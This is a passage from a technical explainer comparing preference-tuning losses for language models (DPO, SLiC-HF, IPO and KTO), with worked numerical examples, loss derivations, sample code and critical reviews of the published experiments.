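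*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this matters. A policy chooses among three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. It starts by choosing each a third of the time, and its single adjustable setting can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If $\beta$ is 10, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to about 30%, that of the second-best rises to about 37%, and the policy's average score drops slightly.

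This happens even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. RLHF with the correct scores would move the setting in the opposite direction, because it averages the reward over everything the policy might write, including the best response. Gopalan and colleagues designed the example to make DPO fail, and a model with billions of weights is far more flexible. Still, the example shows that DPO's result can depend on which pairs are common in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues' modified loss, AuxDPO, matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in their language-model tests.

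Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out more generally which method does better when each has unlimited data and perfect training:

- If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, RLHF and DPO do equally well.
- If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better.
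- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it never passes the preferences through that weaker model.
- If both are too limited, either method can win.

A weak reward model is a realistic possibility. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

With limited data, the methods can differ even when both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. A reward model that exploits this can reduce its error to roughly $(k \log d)/n$ with $n$ samples, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. This task is also artificial, so the ratio is a poor guide to any particular chatbot, but two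 methods with the same ideal solution can need very different amounts of data to approach it.

### The gradient and a worked example

In terms of the implicit reward, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

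Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ term weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly therefore have the most influence, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

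The reference model is frozen and affects the gradient only through this weight, so removing the weight would also remove the reference model's influence. Rafailov and colleagues tested a method without the weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When given Reddit posts to summarize, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so without the weight, training can always improve the objective by making the rejected response less likely.

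This worked example uses the beach pair with $\beta = 0.1$. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so 30 tokens averaging −1.4 give −42.

| Summary | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the policy after some training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | 2 |
| Rejected | −43 | −45 | −2 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so for every pair, both log-ratios and the margin between them are initially 0, regardless of which response the model assigns a higher probability. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.5.

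After some training, the margin is $2 - (-2) = 4$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60. The loss has fallen to about 0.513 and the weight to about 0.40, so this pair now affects the model's update somewhat less than at the start.

The chosen summary is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. Yet the implicit reward still predicts only a 60% chance that a labeller would prefer the chosen summary. The margin would have to reach 10 for the implicit reward to predict 73%, as the separate reward model did for this pair.

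With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 2 would be enough. The margin of 4 in the table would give a loss of about 0.13 and a weight of about 0.12, so the pair would have little further influence. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets smaller changes in probability account for the same choices, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Only the margin enters the loss, which means that the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely.

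### The code and what it costs to run

Once a program has the four log-probabilities, the loss takes four lines of PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks. This version follows the code in the DPO paper, with the numbers from the example as comments:

```python
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected      # -40 - (-45) = 5
reference_gap = ref_chosen - ref_rejected         # -42 - (-43) = 1
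margin = policy_gap - reference_gap               # 5 - 1 = 4
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * margin).mean()        # 0.513 when beta = 0.1
```

The program gets these log-probabilities by running the recorded responses through the two models. It never generates text, and it needs no value network, advantages or clipping.

By the earlier byte count, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model take 126 GB, half of what PPO's four networks take. Because the reference model never changes, Lambert recommends running it over the whole dataset once, storing its log-probabilities and removing it from memory before training starts. That leaves 112 GB, the same as for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert estimates that removing the reference model halves peak memory, but by the byte count it saves only 14 GB, or about 11%.

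In most of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 64 and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For Reddit summaries they raised $\beta$ to 0.5. Other groups needed some time to get good results, which Lambert attributes partly to DPO working best with surprisingly low learning rates.

The data also have to suit the reference model. Ideally, developers would sample both responses in each pair from the reference model and have people compare them, but they would rather reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference. This makes the dataset's responses more typical of what the reference model would write.

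### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the film-review task, the model was given the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly what each method was supposed to maximise. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening.

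They then carried out 22 training runs. For DPO they tried four values of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 5, and for PPO four targets for the KL divergence, from 3 to 12. The other runs used unlikelihood training and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of a learned reward model.

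Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this last result suggests that PPO did not optimise it well. The researchers tried to give PPO a fair chance by using a modified version with normalised rewards and further tuning. Even so, a few PPO runs by a team proposing a replacement can't establish how well PPO could perform if experts ran it.

For summarisation, they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. As noted earlier, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning only on the chosen summaries brought little improvement over the starting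 model, so the comparison with rejected summaries mattered.

The researchers also tested the two Reddit-trained policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. Both policies lost most of the comparisons, but DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text even though PPO had also trained on Reddit prompts without preference labels.

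Because GPT-4 was the main judge, Rafailov and colleagues checked its judgments against those of 24 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, where the team worked. In 272 judgments comparing DPO and PPO summaries, the volunteers preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With a sampling error of three to four percentage points, DPO was probably better, but its lead could have been anywhere from slight to substantial.

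GPT-4's choices depended on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would make PPO the winner. When they also asked for conciseness, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the volunteers'. On individual DPO-PPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time under the first wording and 67% under the second, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 was about as reliable as another person, but rewording the question changed DPO's win rate by seven points, which is more than a four-point difference between methods.

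For dialogue, the DPO researchers used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending with a chosen and a rejected answer. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers, then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the chosen answers in the test set. Among the methods with practical compute requirements, only DPO improved on the chosen answers.

DPO also did as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 answers and a reward model picks one. All that extra generation makes it a demanding baseline, but it was only a stand-in for PPO, so the dialogue results don't include a direct comparison with PPO.

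GPT-4, the judge, also made a plain mistake in one of the sample conversations. A user asked for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's chosen answer was 11. The DPO model said nine, then rambled about a supposed "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 preferred 11 and called it correct. In another example, the DPO model gave a long, plausible account of America's entry into the Second World War that included an organisation that never existed, and GPT-4 rightly preferred the dataset's answer.

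The experiments gave good evidence that DPO could train a useful model with little tuning. They gave weaker evidence that it matched or beat PPO, and Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse in later comparisons.

### SLiC-HF, a method from the same month

DPO was not the only attempt to avoid reinforcement learning in May 2023. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, a paper from Google, proposed another loss on preference pairs:

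$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}(\theta) = \max\!\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{SFT}}\mid x)$$

The first part raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's until the gap between them reaches $\delta$. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is supervised fine-tuning on a good response $y_{\text{SFT}}$. It keeps the policy close to its starting point without a reference model in memory.

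In the worked example, the chosen summary starts at −42 and the rejected one at −43. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so the gap is already large enough and the first part of SLiC-HF's loss is zero. DPO compares each summary with the reference model, so its loss starts at 0.693 and training pushes the summaries apart. SLiC-HF's rule is reasonable, but it isn't derived from the RLHF objective, so it has no equivalent of Theorem 1 to show which reward the policy is maximising.

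Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on Reddit summaries. The direct version trained on the recorded human comparisons, as DPO does. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, which the team suspected was because it trained on text written by other models. The other version converged reliably. In that version, the fine-tuned model wrote eight new summaries of each post, and a separate ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, sorted them into pairs.

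The ranking model was also used for evaluation, and it rated the direct version's summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time. For the version with new summaries, the figure was 86%, which is probably too high because the same model had selected that version's training pairs.

In a stronger test, human judges compared a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from Stiennon and colleagues, and preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time. When an ordinary reward model chose the training pairs instead of the ranking model, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at about 37 words compared with 33, and at equal length the two methods did about equally well. Matching a policy nearly eight times as large is still impressive, although the ranking model that chose the training pairs had 11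 billion parameters.

SLiC-HF saves a similar amount of memory to DPO. Zhao and colleagues count one network's weights in memory during SLiC-HF training and four networks' weights during PPO. Even the version of SLiC-HF that uses newly generated summaries can produce them all before training begins, because they come from a model that doesn't change, whereas PPO has to generate text during training.

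*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more methods from this period, RRHF and PRO, which train on ranked lists of responses and raise the average log-probability per token of the better responses relative to the worse ones. RRHF still uses a reward model to rank the responses. Lambert notes that SLiC-HF came out slightly before DPO, and attributes its failure to catch on to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

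## What does IPO change?

SLiC-HF stops pushing two responses apart once the margin between them is large enough, but DPO continues because a wider margin always lowers its loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can leave the KL penalty with no effect. The paper's alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), uses the same preference pairs and the same two models as DPO, but sets a target for the margin.

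### When one response always wins

Suppose every labeller prefers the fuller beach summary to the shorter one, so the preference probability is 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives this probability as $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the difference between the two summaries' scores. Because $\sigma(z)$ stays below 1 for any finite $z$, only an infinite difference fits the data. The best policy's margin is this difference divided by $\beta$, so it is infinite too, and the policy never writes the shorter summary, whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 1,000.

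People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but a small sample of them often is. If 80% of people would choose the fuller summary and three people label the pair, there is a 52% chance that all three agree. With one labeller, the recorded preference is always unanimous, and it favours the shorter summary one time in five. In that case, DPO pushes the policy away from the summary most people prefer, with no finite margin at which it stops. Azar and colleagues expect this kind of overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and responses that few labels bear on any one of them.

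RLHF uses the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry model, but it is partly protected because developers stop training the reward model long before its scores approach infinity. The underfitted reward model gives the two summaries scores that differ by a finite amount. If the difference is 3, the best margin is 30 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 3 with $\beta = 1$, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy whenever the best-fitting scores are finite, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the unanimous case, RLHF does better because it fits the data less closely.

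Developers can also stop DPO early. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight is down to 0.01 by the time the margin reaches 46, so the margin stays finite in any real run. But its final value then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and much less on $\beta$ than the derivation of DPO suggests.

### A general objective

To find out where the problem comes from, Azar and colleagues wrote down an objective that covers RLHF, DPO and their own method:

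$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim \mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy generates a response $y$, which is compared with a response $y'$ drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. $P(y \succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ given the prompt $x$. The function $\Psi$, which can be any non-decreasing function, converts this probability into a reward.

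One choice of $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Averaging over the responses $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus an amount that depends only on the prompt, so with this choice the general objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds have no upper limit, which is why the reward can become infinite. They also exaggerate small improvements when a response already wins almost every time. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, but so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, a change few users would notice.

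IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the reward for a response is its win rate against the opponents. This lies between 0 and 1, so the reward can't become infinite and overwhelm the KL penalty. IPO also doesn't assume that every response has a score, so it can handle cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Deriving the squared loss

A developer could train a model to estimate win rates and maximise them with reinforcement learning, but that would bring back the machinery that DPO removed. Azar and colleagues instead start from the exact solution, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Write $w(x,y)$ for the win rate of $y$ against $\mu$, and $h_\pi(x,y,y')$ for the log-ratio of $y$ minus that of $y'$. The best policy has the same form as before, with $w$ in place of $r$, and the sum over all responses cancels when two log-ratios are subtracted:

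$$h_{\pi^*}(x,y,y') = \frac{w(x,y) - w(x,y')}{\beta}$$

Finding a policy whose margins equal the right-hand side is a regression problem, so the natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs drawn from $\mu$. This loss has only one minimum, local or global, provided that $\mu$ and the reference model can produce the same set of responses.

The win rates are unknown, however, and the dataset records only a label $I$ for each pair, which is 1 if the labeller preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. For any one pair, $I$ is a poor estimate of the difference between two win rates. But $h_\pi$ has one term for each response, and the dataset compares each response with many others. The average of a response's labels over these comparisons is its win rate. Azar and colleagues prove that using $I/\beta$ as the regression target changes the total loss only by a constant.

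The proof requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's does not meet this condition.

Every preference pair then counts twice. In the order $(y_w, y_l)$ its label is 1 and its target is $1/\beta$. In the order $(y_l, y_w)$ its label is 0 and its target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

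$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

In code, this replaces one line of DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. The beach pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 25, and the loss falls to 1 when the margin reaches 4. At 5, the pair no longer affects the update. If updates for other pairs raise the margin to 7, the loss rises to 4 and later updates on this pair push the margin back toward 5.

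DPO's loss never pulls a pair's margin back like this. Neither does a version of SLiC that includes the reference model, with the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta h_{\pi_\theta})$, though it stops pushing the margin up at 10. Tang, Guo and colleagues group all three losses into a family they call generalized preference optimization. The losses differ in the convex function they apply to the margin, and its shape determines how strongly each loss keeps the policy close to the reference model.

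### The two summaries again

Suppose again that the model can write only the two beach summaries, that the reference model writes each half the time, and that the dataset's responses are sampled with the same probabilities. If 80% of people prefer the fuller summary, DPO's best margin is the log-odds of 0.8 (about 1.386) divided by $\beta$, which is about 13.9 when $\beta = 0.1$.

IPO compares the fuller summary with a copy of itself half the time, which counts as a tie, and with the shorter summary the other half. The fuller summary's win rate is therefore $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. The shorter summary's is 0.35, so the best margin is $0.3/0.1 = 3$. If everyone prefers the fuller summary, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the best margin is 5.

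| People who prefer the fuller summary | $\beta$ | DPO's best margin | IPO's best margin | Fuller summary's share under DPO | Under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 13.9 | 3 | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.39 | 0.3 | 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 0.1 | infinite | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 100% | 62% |

When everyone agrees, $\beta$ does not affect DPO's solution, but IPO's solution moves from 99% towards an even split as $\beta$ rises. The table also shows that the same $\beta$ constrains the policy much more tightly under IPO. To reach DPO's margin of 13.9 on the 80% pair, IPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.02. Comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ therefore mostly measures how far each lets the policy move.

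### Experiments without a language model

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses from a short list of actions. The tests involved no text or language model. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, one per action. At each setting, they trained it for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds.

In one test, the dataset contained three comparisons, with a beating b, b beating c and a beating c. DPO's policy ended up choosing a every time, at every value of $\beta$. IPO's policy was closer to the reference policy's even split at higher $\beta$. By the formula above, its exact solution with $\beta = 1$ chooses a, b and c about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between a and c is 6.7, which is more than the target of 5. This can happen because the target applies to each recorded pair, but one policy has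 to fit all three pairs, so minimizing the loss gives a compromise between them. The margin in IPO's exact solution can't exceed $1/\beta$, because two win rates can't differ by more than 1.

Another test included an action, c, that never wins. The team reports that DPO drove the probability of c to zero for every $\beta$, while IPO lowered it only gradually. This would matter a lot in practice, since most possible responses appear rarely in a dataset and many never win. But the dataset printed in the paper can't produce that result. It has a beating b once and b beating a once, so c never appears, and neither loss would change c's number. Presumably the real dataset included a comparison that c lost.

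The last test used four actions, A to D. A beat B 99% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, C beat A 75% of the time, and D beat each of the others 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A, which the team attributes to A's 99% win rate against B. This is also puzzling, because if every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank actions by their total wins, which would put D first under DPO as well. The two methods could disagree if some pairs came up more often than others, but the paper doesn't describe the sampling.

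The argument about unanimous preferences is simple algebra and doesn't depend on these experiments. Azar and colleagues left to future work whether it matters in a network with billions of weights that learns from many similar pairs with conflicting labels.

### Hugging Face's comparison

Hugging Face ran one of the early public comparisons of DPO, IPO and KTO on real chat models. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes the set-up, and the collection *comparing dpo with ipo and kto* contains the models and data. The team tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with each loss, using the UltraFeedback dataset for the supervised version of Zephyr and AI feedback based on OpenOrca for OpenHermes-2.5. They tried ten values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.9, for each combination of model and loss, for 60 runs in total.

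Trying many values of $\beta$ makes sense because IPO's target margin is 50 at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 0.56 at $\beta = 0.9$. The team found 0.01 effective in some configurations. However, they kept the learning rate fixed, which could disadvantage a loss that needs a different one. The description of the set-up contains no ranking of the three methods.

The code also caused trouble. TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference tuning, offered IPO as an option in its DPO trainer. *RLHF and alternatives*, a guide from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, warned that because of a discrepancy, readers had to use TRL's main branch, which contains changes not yet released. Anyone who had tested IPO with an earlier release might have been testing a different method.

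An implementation can easily change the method by averaging over tokens instead of summing. Azar and colleagues' formula sums over tokens, so a target margin of 5 amounts to 1/6 per token for two 30-token summaries, but only 1/60 for two 300-token answers. If a program averages instead, the same target requires a difference of 5 per token, or 150 in total for the summaries. Settings that work in one version would therefore not work in the other.

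### What the margin leaves open

IPO controls only the difference between the two log-ratios. The beach pair has a loss of zero if the chosen summary's log-ratio is 2.5 and the rejected one's is −2.5. The loss is also zero if they are −10 and −15, although the chosen summary is then about 22,000 times less likely than before training. So with IPO, as with DPO, chosen responses can lose probability during training.

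That probability can go to responses that aren't in the data. An appendix to the IPO paper gives an example with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the dataset. The loss fixes the ratio between those two, but its value is the same whether they share 99% of the probability or 1%, with the unseen response getting the rest. The KL term in the original objective would penalize an extreme split, but neither IPO's squared loss nor DPO's loss measures KL divergence.

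IPO's solution also depends on which responses each one is compared against. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed way of sampling responses guarantees that IPO ranks first any response that beats all others head to head. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. If the dataset samples all three equally, A's win rate is about 57% and B's is 63%, because B beats C more often than A does. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three equal probability, IPO's best policy writes B nearly twice as often as A, even though most people prefer A to B.

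If only a tenth of the samples are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, A leads B by 55.5% to 50.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable way of sampling always exists when one response beats all the others, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the preferences that the data were meant to be used to learn. If preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model, IPO preserves the ranking however the responses are sampled. Sampling can still affect how strongly the policy favours the top responses.

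### Online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed opponents with the current policy. In online IPO, the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt, a trained preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer one to the other, and training updates the policy with the usual squared loss.

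With the KL penalty included, offline IPO finds the policy that does best against the dataset's responses, while online IPO finds a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's average update is the same as in self-play, where a policy learns by competing with a copy of itself. Online DPO generally has a different solution.

Online IPO was tested on news summaries, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. The judge, Google's language model PaLM 2, preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of about four points across random seeds. It also preferred them to online SLiC's 61% of the time. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, did about as well as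 online IPO.

Online IPO also beat a reinforcement learning baseline 79% of the time, but that figure deserves less weight because the baseline was a plain policy-gradient method rather than PPO, and the team chose its settings after 10,000 steps. They trained the other methods for 30,000 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best against the baseline. The comparison between IPO and DPO is fairer because both went through the same search over five values of $\beta$. The two behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell faster at larger ones, as expected from the two-summary example.

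These results don't confirm the original diagnosis of DPO. The loss weighted both orders of each pair by the preference model's probabilities, so an 80% preference entered training as 80%. DPO's best margin is finite with labels like these, so IPO's lead must have had some other cause, at least in part. The experiment also covers just one task with a fairly small model.

### Repeated rounds of training

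Developers often alternate between collecting preferences on a model's responses and training the next version on those preferences. Chen and colleagues study a simplified form of this loop, in which each round sets the model directly to IPO's exact solution. They vary how much of the new data comes from the current policy and how far the reference model moves towards that policy.

If preferences are circular, online IPO training may never settle. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Suppose also that all the data come from the current policy, and that the reference model stays fixed and gives the three responses equal probability. The Nash equilibrium that online IPO targets is then to write each response a third of the time. But if $\beta$ is below about 0.17, a policy that starts close to this equilibrium moves away and keeps circling it. Above about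 0.26, Chen and colleagues' result guarantees that the policy converges from any starting point. If the latest policy completely replaces the reference model after each round, no value of $\beta$ prevents the circling.

When preferences form a clear ranking, training can make the policy's responses less varied. The top response wins more often, so it appears more often in the next round's data. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, the small advantages add up until the policy produces only the top response. A partly fixed reference model prevents this complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to collapsing if $\beta$ is small.

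To test this with realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues built tables of win probabilities from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Each table covered four responses to one prompt. They kept 118 circular tables and 4,924 with a clear ranking, and ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each. Circling and collapse both became stronger with smaller values of $\beta$, more data from the current policy or a faster-moving reference model. They did not train a language model, and the circular tables were partly a result of the method, which picked a quality at random for each pair of responses. Training in small steps may also be steadier than jumping to the exact solution, as the formula does. A parallel analysis of DPO found the same two problems, so switching between the losses would not remove them. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some data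 from a fixed source, holding the reference model closer to its original version and penalising drift more heavily.

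## What does KTO change?

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Most chatbot users see a single answer and, at most, click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a loss that can use those clicks directly.

Each KTO training record contains a prompt, one response and a label that marks the response as good or bad. One user might give a thumbs-up to the fuller beach summary, while another gives a thumbs-down to a summary of a post about a broken laptop. KTO can use both records as they are, whereas DPO can't use either unless someone finds a second response to the same post and compares the two.

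Ethayarajh and colleagues expected a single label to be a weaker signal than a comparison, but hoped the larger supply of labels would make up for it. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO even on the same data. Later tests by other groups have been less favourable to KTO.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between uncertain outcomes, such as gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as the money they have now. They show loss aversion, meaning a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. They also show diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between winning \$100 and \$200 feels larger than the difference between \$1,100 and \$1,200.

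In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. With their median estimates, the perceived value of an outcome $z$ relative to the reference point $z_0$ is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0\\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

A \$100 gain has a value of about 58, and a \$100 loss has a value of about −129. This is why many people refuse to bet \$100 on a coin toss, even though they would break even on average.

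Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO and PPO's clipped objective already resemble this model, which may partly explain why they work. In DPO, for example, the rejected response acts as a reference point for the chosen one. The team also tried an offline version of PPO that replaced the reward model with fixed rewards of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, at 30 billion parameters. This suggested that labeling responses as good or bad might be enough, given a suitable loss.

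### Building the loss

In KTO, a response's log-ratio, $s(x,y)$, takes the place of money. A good response counts as a gain if its log-ratio is above the reference point $z_0$, and a bad response counts as a gain if its log-ratio is below it.

Tversky and Kahneman's power function caused numerical problems in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$. This is steepest at the reference point and flattens out on both sides, which gives it diminishing sensitivity. The value of a response is

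$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - s(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$ just keeps the loss positive. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner, which in practice holds the policy closer to the reference model, as in DPO.

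The two weights are meant to represent loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in KTO a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, yet it gives the same equal defaults. KTO does keep the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles.

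The shape of the curve determines which examples influence training. Apart from $\beta$ and the weights, the gradient for a response is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at the reference point and approaches zero far from it in either direction. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a response labelled good has a log-ratio 46 below the reference point, its gradient weight is only 0.01, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.99 to a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 46. KTO therefore largely ignores examples that conflict strongly with the policy. This helps when the labels are wrong, but KTO can also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

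### Estimating the reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, or the average log-ratio of responses that the policy would write itself. Generating those responses during training would be slow, so KTO reuses the ones already in the batch. It matches each prompt with the response to the next prompt, so the beach post might go with the summary of the laptop post. With $m$ examples in the batch, the estimate is

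$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where the last prompt goes with the first response. If four mismatched examples have log-ratios of 2.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 1. If the average is negative, the program uses 0, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the correctly matched responses would give a worse estimate because people often picked them for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios are unusually large. The mismatched estimate is also biased, since the policy would rarely answer the beach post with advice about a laptop. Computing it requires at least two examples per batch and one more pass through the network.

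KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the reference point affects how much KTO changes a response's probability, but not whether it raises or lowers it. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same good responses, the estimate of $z_0$ soon approaches zero, and they can set $z_0$ to 0 instead of estimating it.

### One good and one bad response

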